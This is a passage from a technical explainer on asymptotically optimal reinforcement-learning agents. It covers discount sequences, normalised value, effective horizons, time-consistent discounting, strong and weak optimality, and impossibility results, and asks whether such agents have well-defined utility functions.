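# Asymptotic utility functions: whether an agent that converges to optimal behaviour has a well-defined utility

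## The question and the notions it uses

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Theories of sequential choice, in which an agent acts, observes the result and acts again without end, often use a weaker standard. An agent that starts out ignorant of its surroundings has to spend time exploring them, so it cannot act optimally from the beginning and can only be required to approach optimal behaviour over time. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two exact definitions of this requirement, which it calls asymptotic optimality. An agent can meet the requirement while ignoring some differences in reward forever, so it is unclear whether such an agent has a well-defined utility function or only part of one.

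An agent chooses between a blue button and a red button at every step, forever. Blue always gives a reward of 1/2. Red gives 1/2 + 1/t at step t, except at step 1, where it gives 1 so that no reward exceeds 1. Red therefore gives 0.6 at step 10, 0.51 at step 100 and 0.501 at step 1,000, always more than blue. The agent tries both buttons for a while and then presses only blue. From then on, it gets less at every step than red would have given, but the difference keeps shrinking.

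One can describe this agent as preferring red and making a mistake that shrinks towards zero, or as indifferent between the buttons, at least late in its life. Or perhaps its behaviour supports neither description, and there is no fact about whether it prefers red. A designer who built the agent to collect payments will lean towards the first description, while someone who has only watched it press blue a million times may see little reason to.

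### Histories, policies and rewards

A history is the finite sequence of actions and observations so far. If the agent has pressed blue, then red, then red again, its history consists of those three presses and the payments 1/2, 1 and 5/6. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. "Always press blue" is a policy, and so is "press red until step 1,000 and blue afterwards". *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that behaviour can change a great deal under one fixed policy, because the history the policy responds to keeps growing. An agent that learns and drops old habits is still following a single policy.

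The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. The buttons are a deterministic environment, in which the payment depends only on the button's colour and the step number.

A reward function assigns each step a number between 0 and 1, depending on the history. In the button example, the obvious reward is the payment itself. Lattimore and Hutter have the environment send the reward along with the observation. A separate reward function covers the same cases and also lets us change the rewards without changing the environment. For example, we could keep the same buttons but give a reward of 1 for blue and 0 for red, whatever they pay, and then the agent that settled on blue would be making no mistake.

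A utility function assigns a number to each infinite history. This number is usually a weighted sum of rewards, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) treats that sum as a special case and extends the theory to a much wider class of utility functions. In the button example, a utility function might assign 1 to every history in which the agent presses red infinitely often and 0 to every other history, regardless of the payments.

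The weights come from a discount sequence, a list of non-negative numbers γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … with a finite sum. Without these weights, the payments would sum to infinity both for an agent that always presses blue and for one that always presses red, so we could not tell from the sums which agent does better. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where γₜ = γᵗ for some discount factor γ below one, such as 0.9. Another choice is γₜ = 1/(t(t+1)), whose weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … sum to 1.

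Each step has a fixed weight, however far away the step is. Step 100 carries the same weight whether the agent considers it at step 1 or at step 99. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls such discounting time-consistent.

### Why value has to be normalised

Write Γₜ for the weight that remains at step t, that is, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ and so on. The normalised value of a policy at step t is the expected discounted reward from that step on, divided by the remaining weight:

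normalised value at step t = expectation of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …) / Γₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t. This is a weighted average of future rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1. For the policy that always presses blue it equals 1/2 at every step, whatever the discount sequence. For the policy that always presses red, with γ = 0.9, it comes to about 0.706 at step 1, 0.563 at step 10 and 0.509 at step 100.

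Cohen and colleagues explain that without the division, the value of every policy would converge to 0 and all results about the limit would be trivial. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the undivided sum from step t on lies between 0 and Γₜ, the sum of the remaining weights. The weights have a finite sum, so Γₜ goes to 0 as t grows. The undivided values of any two policies differ by at most Γₜ, so that difference also goes to 0, and every policy counts as optimal in the limit.

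Suppose a grey button gives no reward. With γ = 0.9, the undivided advantage of always pressing blue over always pressing grey is 4.5 at step 1, about 0.00013 at step 100, and less than four billionths at step 200. By this measure, an agent that always pressed grey would count as optimal in the limit, even though it never received any reward. Dividing by the remaining weight makes its shortfall 1/2 at every step.

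Dividing by Γₜ does not change how policies rank at a given step, because Γₜ is the same for every policy. Since Γₜ must never be zero, Lattimore and Hutter rule out discount sequences that are zero from some step onward. Under geometric discounting, Γₜ = γᵗ/(1−γ), so the normalised value is (1−γ) times the expectation of rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, the ordinary discounted sum starting at step t.

Normalising does change what is measured, though. At step 1, with γ = 0.9, everything from step 100 onwards makes up about three parts in a hundred thousand of the total weight, so an agent that only wanted a high discounted sum from the start could ignore it and lose almost nothing. The normalised value at step 100 rescales that remainder to a total weight of 1. Asymptotic optimality is a standard about this remainder, which keeps shrinking but is rescaled at each step. Even after rescaling, the difference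 between blue and red fades, since from step t on no two payments differ by more than 1/t. This makes the buttons a harder case than the grey one.

### What makes a utility function well-defined

To say that an agent has a well-defined utility function, one needs a standard for when two utility functions are really the same. Ordinary expected-utility theory supplies one, and it rests on preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed on such preferences in 1944:

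- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if it finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then it finds L at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in its ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

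If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the agent does. This function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Temperature scales differ in the same way, since multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the Fahrenheit reading for the same temperature.

A ranking of outcomes that are certain fixes only their order, so any utility function that keeps the order represents it equally well. Preferences over lotteries also fix how far apart the utilities are, once a zero and a unit are chosen. Suppose the outcomes are whole infinite histories with the buttons, where pressing blue for ever has utility 0 and pressing red for ever has utility 1. The agent can choose between the certain history with red at step 10 and blue at every other step, and a lottery that yields red for ever with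 probability p and blue for ever otherwise. The utility of the single red press is the p at which the agent is indifferent.

For an agent that ranks histories by discounted payments with γ = 0.9, this p follows from the definitions. Red at step 10 adds 0.9¹⁰ × 1/10, or about 0.035, to the discounted sum, and red at every step adds about 1.85, so p is about 0.019. For a single red press at step 100, p is small but definite, at roughly one in seven million. A utility function on which red at step 100 was worth no more than blue would give p = 0, and rescaling or adding a constant can't turn one function into the other. So by the ordinary standard, utility functions that differ only over late red presses are different, however late the presses come.

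Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, put the same standard in terms borrowed from linguistics. A utility of 4.3 has meaning only through the preference relation that the whole function represents, and two functions have the same meaning when they represent the same preferences.

For reward functions, the standard depends on the setting. Leike notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided that the interaction never ends. The constant d makes no difference because it adds the same amount, d times Γ₁, to the utility of every infinite history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over finite histories, add one condition on how preferences carry over from one step to the next, and obtain a reward function that is unique up to a scale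 factor only. They don't allow an added constant because histories in their setting can differ in length, so a bonus for every step could favour the longer ones.

Bowling and colleagues also stress the difference between being indifferent and having no preference, which matters for the agent at the blue button. An indifferent agent judges that an apple and a banana would satisfy it equally. An agent with no preference makes no judgement between them, so it violates completeness and no single utility function represents it. Transitivity gives a way to tell the two cases apart. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one of them, however small, must make the agent prefer it. If the agent has no preference, it may still have none after a small improvement.

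At step t, red pays 1/t more than blue, so an agent that values every extra bit of payment cannot be indifferent between them. Describing the agent as indifferent therefore attributes a different utility function to it, one that gives the late extras no value. A long run of blue presses does not establish whether the agent is indifferent. Leike observes that when two actions have equal value, an optimal policy may take either of them or choose at random. An indifferent agent may therefore press blue every time.

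### Two questions and two limits

The question of whether the agent has a well-defined utility function combines two questions that can have different answers. Suppose a designer chooses a reward function and a discount sequence, and builds an agent that is asymptotically optimal for them. The designer may ask whether every detail of the agent's given utility function affects which agents count as asymptotically optimal. For example, would the same agents have qualified if the reward for red had been exactly 1/2? An observer who knows nothing of the design asks instead whether the agent's behaviour determines exactly one utility function, up to scale and an additive constant.

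The answers differ for an agent that presses red at every step. It is optimal for the payments from the first step, so its designer can find no payment that it neglects. But it is equally optimal for a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue, and an observer who sees only the presses cannot tell which of the two it pursues.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between what a utility function corresponds to and how one finds out what it is. Constructivists hold that an agent's preferences define its utility function, so no further facts could be relevant. Some realists think there is other evidence, such as introspection. Even on the constructivist view, an agent's preferences go beyond its behaviour, because they cover lotteries that nobody will ever offer it. The agent at the buttons faces the same choice over and over, so an observer could fail to find a unique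 utility function even though the agent has one.

There are also two ways to take the limit. Asymptotic optimality keeps the discount sequence fixed and lets time grow, so the agent is assessed at step 100, step 10,000 and so on with the same weights. The alternative is to stay at step 1 and let the discount factor rise towards one, from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, so that the agent becomes more patient. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, treats these as distinct limits, but he also shows that an agent can become more patient as it ages. Under the weights 1/(t(t+1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies in the next t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as t grows.

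The second limit has its own notion of optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and one (definition restated in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026). The agent that settles on blue is not Blackwell optimal, because any shortfall disqualifies a policy, however small, and at every discount factor between zero and one the agent would have done better to stay with red.

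## How much weight a single reward keeps under different discounting

How much a single reward counts for in the normalised value depends on how fast the discount sequence uses up the remaining weight Γₜ. The effective horizon measures this. Leike, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

Hₜ(ε) = the smallest k for which Γₜ₊ₖ / Γₜ ≤ ε

where ε is the share of the remaining weight that one is prepared to leave out. With ε = 0.1, the horizon is the number of steps, starting with step t, that together hold at least 90% of the remaining weight. Leike also proves that if two policies act alike up to step m, their normalised values at step t differ by at most Γₘ/Γₜ. So two policies that agree throughout the 90% horizon differ in value by at most 0.1, whatever they do afterwards.

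Under geometric discounting, Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ equals γᵏ, which does not depend on t. The 90% horizon is the smallest k with γᵏ ≤ 0.1, which is ln 0.1 / ln γ rounded up. This is 22 steps for γ = 0.9, 230 steps for 0.99 and 2,302 steps for 0.999. The horizon is the same at every time step, so the agent never becomes more far-sighted.

With weights 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the step number. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the sum from step t onward cancels down to Γₜ = 1/t. Then Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ = t/(t+k), which falls to 0.1 when k reaches 9t. The 90% horizon is therefore 9 steps at step 1, 900 at step 100 and 90,000 at step 10,000. An agent with γ = 0.999 looks further ahead than this one through step 255 and less far after that. Hutter recommends weights of this type because they don't require fixing a time scale in advance. He adds that people of age k seem to plan for perhaps the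 next k years.

Other sequences give horizons between and beyond these two. For weights k^(−β) with β above one, the horizon is again roughly proportional to age, about 2.2t when β = 3. For the weights 1/(k ln² k), starting at step 2, the remaining weight is about 1/ln t and the 90% horizon is about t¹⁰, or ten billion steps at step 10. For e^(−√k)/√k, the remaining weight is about 2e^(−√t). Solving √(t+h) − √t = ln 10 for the horizon h gives about 4.6√t + 5.3, which grows without bound but shrinks relative to the agent's age. At step 10,000 it is about 466 steps.

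Weights can also fall so fast that the horizon shrinks. With weights exp(−k²), the current step always holds more than 90% of the remaining weight, so the shrinking only shows up at a smaller ε. To cover all but a millionth of the remaining weight, the agent must count three steps at steps 1 and 2, two at steps 3 to 6, and one from step 7 on.

### The share of the present step

The share of the remaining weight that the present step holds is γₜ/Γₜ. For each of the three main cases it follows directly from the definitions:

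- With weights γᵗ, the remaining weight is γᵗ/(1−γ), so the share is 1 − γ at every step.
- With weights 1/(t(t+1)), the remaining weight is 1/t, so the share is 1/(t+1), which goes to zero.
- With weights exp(−t²), the remaining weight is exp(−t²) times 1 + e^(−(2t+1)) + e^(−(4t+4)) + …. Everything after the 1 vanishes as t grows, so the share goes to one. It is 0.952 at step 1 and 0.993 at step 2, and by step 10 it is within a billionth of one.

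Hutter calls the inverse of this share, Γₜ/γₜ, the quasi-horizon. It is the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every step used as much as the present one. The quasi-horizon is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and t + 1 steps for the weights 1/(k(k+1)). Hutter shows that the share goes to zero exactly when Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ goes to one for every fixed k, or equivalently, when the effective horizon grows without bound.

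A condition that is easier to check is that the ratio of each weight to the previous one tends to one. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, used this condition to let an agent explore for a while with a loss that goes to zero in the limit. The weights 1/k² satisfy it, and geometric weights do not. The condition is sufficient for the present step's share to go to zero, but not necessary. In a later counterexample, Hutter keeps the weights constant over blocks of steps that double in length, and divides them by four at each new block. The ratio is a quarter at the start of each new block, so it does not tend to one, but the present step's share still goes to zero. A long horizon does not always make learning easy. Lattimore and Hutter prove in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), no policy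 is even weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable deterministic environment.

Suppose instead that every weight is at most λ times the one before, for some λ below one. Then Γₜ is at most γₜ(1 + λ + λ² + …), or γₜ/(1−λ), so the present step always holds at least 1 − λ of the remaining weight. Also, Γₜ₊ₖ is at most λᵏΓₜ, so the horizon can't exceed that of geometric discounting with factor λ. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results for geometric discounting to sequences that fall faster than geometrically, and notes that their horizon has an upper bound across all ages. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) modifies hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by k steps has weight proportional to 1/(1 + κk) for some constant κ. The ratio of successive weights then approaches one, and infinite-horizon problems may no longer be well-posed. The paper therefore caps the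 ratio at a constant below one, so that discounting is hyperbolic at first and geometric later. By the first inequality above, the cap also keeps the present step's share from going to zero.

The shares γₜ/Γₜ cannot shrink too quickly, however far-sighted the agent is. Step t leaves a fraction 1 − γₜ/Γₜ of the weight that remained before it, so the remaining weight is the starting weight multiplied by all these fractions. If each share were below one and their sum were finite, this product would converge to a positive value, but the remaining weight Γₜ must go to zero. So the shares add up to infinity, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. Even if each individual reward eventually counts for almost nothing, infinitely many of them together still count.

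### One changed reward

An agent presses the blue button, worth 1/2, at every step except step n, when it presses the grey one and gets nothing. At each step t ≤ n, the missed reward lowers the agent's normalised value by 1/2 × γₙ/Γₜ. The remaining weight Γₜ falls as t rises, so the missed reward counts for more as step n gets nearer. A single reward has the most weight at its own step, where its share is γₙ/Γₙ, and it no longer counts after that.

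Seen from step 1, a late reward counts for almost nothing under every discount sequence. Seen from the step at which the reward falls, the discount sequences come apart. The following values for step 100 follow from the definitions:

| Weight of step k | 90% horizon at step 100 | Share of step 100, seen from step 1 | Share of step 100, seen from step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9ᵏ | 22 steps | 0.000003 | 0.1 |
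| 0.999ᵏ | 2,302 steps | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 900 steps | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| exp(−k²) | 1 step | less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ | almost exactly 1 |

With γ = 0.9, the loss from the grey press is 0.05 when measured at the step where it happens, whether that is step 100 or step 1,000,000. The loss is below 0.005 when measured 22 or more steps earlier. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), the loss from a grey press at step n is 1/(2(n+1)) when measured at that step, and smaller when measured at any earlier one. Measured at its own step, the loss is therefore about 0.005 for a press at step 100 and about 0.0005 for a press at step 1,000.

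The weights exp(−k²) produce the largest contrast. An agent with these weights that chooses a plan at step 1 has practically no reason to care about step 100. Yet when step 100 arrives, the grey press lowers the rescaled value by almost the full 1/2, since that step holds nearly all of the remaining weight. The two results differ only because the weights are rescaled at step 100. The rest of this subject uses the rescaled standard, under which steeper discounting makes a late reward matter more when its step arrives. A designer who takes very steep discounting to mean indifference to late rewards would therefore be wrong under that standard.

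### Average reward and future discounted value

If a single reward counts for less and less, what does the normalised value measure in the limit? In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter compares it with the average reward, the sum of the rewards from step 1 to step m divided by m. The average reward covers the past up to step m, while the normalised value at step k covers only the future from step k on. Hutter takes one fixed sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, assumes that the weights never increase from one step to the next, and lets m and k go to infinity.

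His main theorem is that, for every such discount sequence and every reward sequence, if both quantities converge, they converge to the same number. Often only one of them converges, and what follows then depends on how the horizon grows. The relevant number is k times the present step's share, or kγₖ/Γₖ.

If this number stays below some fixed bound, the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to age, and whenever the average reward converges, the normalised value converges to the same limit. If the number stays above some positive bound, the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to age, and the average converges whenever the normalised value does. For geometric discounting the number is (1−γ)k, which grows without bound, so convergence of the value guarantees convergence of the average, but not the reverse. For the weights 1/(k ln² k) the number falls towards zero, so convergence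 of the average guarantees convergence of the value, but not the reverse. For 1/(k(k+1)) it is k/(k+1), which lies between 1/2 and 1, so either both quantities converge or neither does.

This number comes from the proof that the average determines the value. Hutter rewrites the normalised value as a combination of average rewards, using the drops γⱼ − γⱼ₊₁ between successive weights as coefficients. The coefficients are never negative, because the weights never increase. If all the averages from some step on lie within η of their limit, the normalised value at a later step k lies within (1 + 2kγₖ/Γₖ)η of it. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the factor multiplying η never exceeds 3, so the error goes to zero as η does. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 201 at step 1,000 and keeps growing with k, so the bound becomes useless.

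Hutter also proves that neither condition can be weakened. For every non-increasing discount sequence that violates one of them, he constructs rewards for which the corresponding inference fails. The assumption that the weights never increase also matters. If every odd step has reward 1 and weight 0, and every even step has reward 0, then the normalised value is always 0 while the average reward tends to 1/2.

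One of his examples has rewards that come in runs, each twice as long as the last: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, sixteen 1s and so on. The average reward is 1/3 after step 3, 5/7 after step 7, 1/3 again after step 15 and 21/31 after step 31. It is 1/3 at the end of every run of 0s and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the runs of 1s. The average has no limit because each new run is longer than all the earlier ones combined and so moves the average back across 1/2.

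How the normalised value of these rewards behaves depends on the horizon. Under geometric discounting, the runs soon become longer than the horizon, so the value is close to 1 at the start of a long run of 1s, close to 0 at the start of a long run of 0s, and never converges. A run that starts at step k ends just before step 2k, and under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), Γ₂ₖ is half of Γₖ. The current run therefore holds half of the remaining weight, the next run a quarter, and the one after that an eighth. The value is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 at the start of a run of 1s and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 at the start of a run of 0s, so it keeps oscillating between the same two numbers as the average.

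Only the weights 1/(k ln² k) produce a limit here. At step 2ʲ, the remaining weight is about 1/(j ln 2), and the run that starts there has about 1/(j+1) of it. As j grows, this share goes to zero and neighbouring runs get nearly equal weight. The value therefore averages over more and more runs of both kinds and converges to 1/2, even though the average reward has no limit.

The theorems bear on utility because the long-run average ignores much of what a reward function specifies. Compare the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Both average 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the normalised value at any step is 0.526 for the sequence whose current reward is 1 and 0.474 for the other, so the difference stays the same size. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the difference at step t is at most the present step's share of the remaining weight, 1/(t+1), because the later terms alternate in sign and shrink. The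 difference between the two sequences therefore tends to zero for an agent whose horizon grows with its age. Whether the long-run average is a good criterion for choosing policies is a separate question.

### Discount sequences that keep plans consistent

The weights can therefore take almost any shape. This may seem to contradict the claim in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) that only geometric discounting (which it calls "exponential") is consistent. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a more general result that removes the apparent contradiction.

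An agent's plans are consistent over time if the policy that looks best at one step still looks best at every later step. People often violate this. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day. Lattimore and Hutter allow an agent to use a different list of weights at each step. They show that its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if the list it uses at each step k is, from step k onward, a positive multiple of the list it used at step 1.

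One direction is immediate, because multiplying all weights by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. For the other direction, suppose the agent must choose between one reward at step 50 and another at step 60, all else being equal. It prefers whichever has the larger product of reward and weight. Some pair of rewards makes the two products equal at step 1. If the ratio between the two weights later changed, the agent would no longer be indifferent, and with slightly adjusted rewards its preference would reverse. The ratio between any two future weights must therefore stay the same throughout the agent's life.

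The result about geometric discounting concerns agents that weight a reward only by how many steps away it is, and so reuse the same list of weights at every step. After one step, a reward that was j + 1 steps away is j steps away. For the new weights to be a multiple of the old ones, the weight for delay j must exceed the weight for delay j + 1 by the same factor for every j, so the weights must be geometric. Robert Strotz established this in 1955. If the weights are attached to fixed steps instead of delays, they don't have to be geometric.

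The same weights can thus give a consistent agent or an inconsistent one. If the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … are attached to time steps, the agent is consistent and its 90% horizon is 9t steps at step t. If they are attached to delays of 0, 1, 2, …, the horizon is always 9 steps, but the agent changes its mind as a reward gets closer. When the reward is 99 steps away, the agent will wait one more step for anything above 2% extra, but when the reward is available immediately, it will wait only if the later one is more than three times as large.

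An inconsistent agent can do very badly. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a one-off reward of t/(t+1) at any step t, or wait. If it weighs the present step and the next one equally and ignores later ones, it first compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. It then compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. At every step it intends to collect the reward at the following one, so it waits forever and receives nothing. With weights 0.9ᵏ, the discounted rewards for the first four steps are 0.45, 0.54, 0.547 and 0.525, so the agent plans to collect at step 3, and does so. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), the discounted rewards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, so the agent collects immediately.

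A window of fixed length that moves along with the agent is therefore inconsistent, but a fixed lifetime is consistent, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) also notes. An agent that counts every reward up to step 1,000 equally and none afterwards never has reason to revise its plan. However, this discounting can't help answer questions about the limit, because it gives no weight to rewards after step 1,000. Lattimore and Hutter bound the agent's loss, judged by its weights at step 1, in terms of the differences between the lists of weights it uses at successive steps, so small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in the weights, do little harm.

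The normalised value meets the consistency condition for every discount sequence that asymptotic optimality allows, because dividing by Γₜ only multiplies the original weights by a positive number. A policy that is optimal after every history under step 1's weights therefore stays optimal at every later step, and the gap between the best value and the agent's own always refers to the same discounted sum. Without consistency, the agent would have different utility functions over infinite histories at different steps, so it would have no single well-defined utility function even before taking a limit. Geometric weights would also make the horizon constant, but none of the definitions require this.

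## What it means to converge to optimal behaviour

At step t, let Vₜ be the normalised value of the agent's policy after the history so far, and let V*ₜ be the highest normalised value that any policy could have from the same point on. The gap V*ₜ − Vₜ is never negative. Lattimore and Hutter use it to define two standards for a given class of environments:

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0 as t → ∞.
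- An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, (1/n) × [(V*₁ − V₁) + (V*₂ − V₂) + … + (V*ₙ − Vₙ)] → 0 as n → ∞.

If the environment or the agent involves chance, the limit must hold with probability 1. A gap that goes to zero also goes to zero on average, so the strong standard implies the weak one. The weak standard lets an agent make bad mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps with such mistakes goes to zero.

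Both values start from the agent's actual history, so neither standard counts what the agent has already lost. Even an agent in a trap, where its actions no longer affect its reward, meets both standards.

For the agent that has settled on the blue button, the gap at step t is at most 1/t. The agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in a class that contains only this environment, although it never again presses the button that gives more reward.

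### Mistakes that never stop

Cohen and colleagues illustrate strong and weak optimality with a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers that give random rewards. The good lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and the bad lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. The best value is therefore 2/3, and each pull of the bad lever yields 1/3 less on average. Under geometric discounting, strong optimality requires the probability of pulling the good lever to approach one, while weak optimality only requires the good lever's share of all pulls to approach one.

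Suppose an agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good lever otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the gap at each of those steps is at least 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.033, however late the step comes. The agent is therefore weakly optimal in this environment but not strongly optimal. A second agent pulls the bad lever at each step t with probability 1/t. Its gap at step t is at most 1/(3t), so it is strongly optimal here. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability 1 this agent also pulls the bad lever infinitely often. In the first million steps, the first agent pulls it 20 times and the second about 14 times on average. Although these rates are similar, the first agent's mistakes are certain beforehand and lower its value in full, while each of the second agent's possible mistakes lowers its value only in proportion to its probability.

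Whether an agent is strongly optimal also depends on the discount sequence. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), a single pull counts for less and less, so the first agent's gap goes to zero and the agent is strongly optimal in this environment as well.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses the schedule 1, 2, 4, 8, … to distinguish the gap from regret, the total reward an agent has lost by a given step compared with the best policy. In the paper's example, one lever always pays 0 and the other always pays 1. Regret grows only logarithmically, but under geometric discounting the gap is at least 1 − γ at every step in the schedule.

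A third standard, asymptotic optimality in mean, requires the expected gap to go to zero. Because the gap lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to requiring that, for any positive tolerance, the probability of a larger gap goes to zero. Strong optimality implies optimality in mean, but neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other. The agent with the fixed schedule 1, 2, 4, 8, … is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean under geometric discounting, because its gaps are deterministic and don't go to zero.

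Conversely, the definitions allow an agent to be optimal in mean but not weakly optimal. For example, an agent divides time into blocks, where block n runs from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. At the start of block n it decides, with probability 1/n, to pull the bad lever throughout the block. The expected gap during block n is at most 1/(3n), which goes to zero, so the agent is optimal in mean. But with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad blocks, and by the end of each one the bad lever accounts for at least half of all pulls so far, so the agent is not weakly optimal.

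### Convergence on every history

Both of Lattimore and Hutter's standards apply only to histories that the agent itself produces. The self-optimising property, which Hutter studied in 2002, requires the gap to go to zero on every infinite history, including those produced by someone else's choices.

A small example shows how much more this requires. Suppose the class contains just two environments, each with two levers. The first lever always gives reward 1/2, while the second gives 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. An agent that tries the second lever at step 1 and then keeps to the better one is optimal from step 2 on, so it is strongly asymptotically optimal. Suppose instead that this agent, or any other, takes over after a long history in which nobody has touched the second lever. If it tries the lever soon, then under geometric discounting it loses about (1−γ)/2 in the environment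 where the lever gives 0, however late it takes over. If it puts the trial off for longer and longer, its value stays near 1/2 in the environment where it could have 1. So no policy is self-optimising for these two environments under geometric discounting. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), an agent loses at most 1/(2(t+1)) by trying the lever at step t, so an agent that tries the second lever whenever it has no record of it is self-optimising.

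Lattimore and Hutter recall Hutter's result that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is AIXI, his theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over computable environments. They add that their own weakly optimal policy cannot be modified to have even an averaged version of this property, because it has to choose its own actions to learn. Asymptotic optimality is a narrower requirement that does not constrain what a policy does after histories it never produces, which is a drawback for anyone trying to infer a utility function from the policy.

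### What deterministic policies cannot do

Lattimore and Hutter's main results are about deterministic policies and the class of all deterministic computable environments. In these environments, a computer program can calculate each observation and reward from the history and the latest action. They argue that if the physical universe is computable, then the largest class of interest is all computable environments, with or without chance.

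The first result is that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, for any computable discount sequence. The proof is easiest to follow with a specific discount factor, such as γ = 0.9. Suppose that a strongly optimal policy exists and acts in an environment with two actions, where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. The best policy always presses up and has a value of 1/2. The next three steps always carry 27.1% of the remaining discount weight, so whenever the agent is about to press down three times in a row, its value is at most 0.729 × 1/2, or about 0.36, which is more than 0.13 below the optimum. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so after some step T it never again presses down three times in a row.

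A second environment is identical until step T. From then on, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down still gives 0, except that the third press in an unbroken run of downs gives 1, and so does every later down press. The agent never makes such a run, so it receives the same rewards and acts the same way as in the first environment, and its value never exceeds 1/2. A policy that pressed down at every step would receive 0 twice and then 1 forever, for a value of 0.81. The gap is at least 0.31 at every step after T, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is strongly optimal.

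For other discount sequences, Lattimore and Hutter replace the three steps with the shortest run of steps that holds more than a quarter of the remaining weight, which makes the final gap at least 1/4. The discount sequence must be computable so that the changed environment is computable and belongs to the class.

The second result is that no computable policy is even weakly optimal, whatever the discount sequence. For any such policy, one can write an environment that runs the policy's program and gives reward 0 for the action it picks and 1 for any other. The optimal value is always 1 and the policy's is always 0, so the average gap stays at 1. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this environment is about as complex as the policy itself and that the real world is not usually so adversarial. They left open whether a program with access to random numbers could succeed. The definitions imply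 that it can't if its action probabilities are computable. The environment can then give reward 1 for whichever of two actions the program is less likely to take, up to a small error of calculation, so the program's expected reward is at most about 1/2 per step, while the best policy gets 1.

The third result is that under the weights 1/(k(k+1)) no policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal. Let up give a reward of 1/2 and down a reward of 1/4, and suppose the agent presses down from step t to step 2t. During the first half of this run, its value is at least 1/16 below the best. These steps are a quarter of all steps up to 2t, so the average gap at step 2t is at least 1/64. A weakly optimal agent can therefore make only finitely many such runs. As before, the changed environment gives a reward of 1 for down after a complete run of this kind, and the agent never finds out. Always pressing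 down from step t has a value of at least 5/8, since half of the remaining weight falls on steps t to 2t − 1, with reward 1/4, and the other half on later steps, with reward 1. The gap is at least 1/8 at every late step, so the average gap does not go to zero.

With a constant horizon, an exploratory run of fixed length always has the same share of the remaining weight, so the agent can repeat it at longer and longer intervals and still spend almost none of its time exploring. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), a run with a comparable share must last about as long as the agent has existed. Lattimore and Hutter believe, but do not prove, that the third result extends to other computable weight sequences whose horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age.

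### Exploring in bursts

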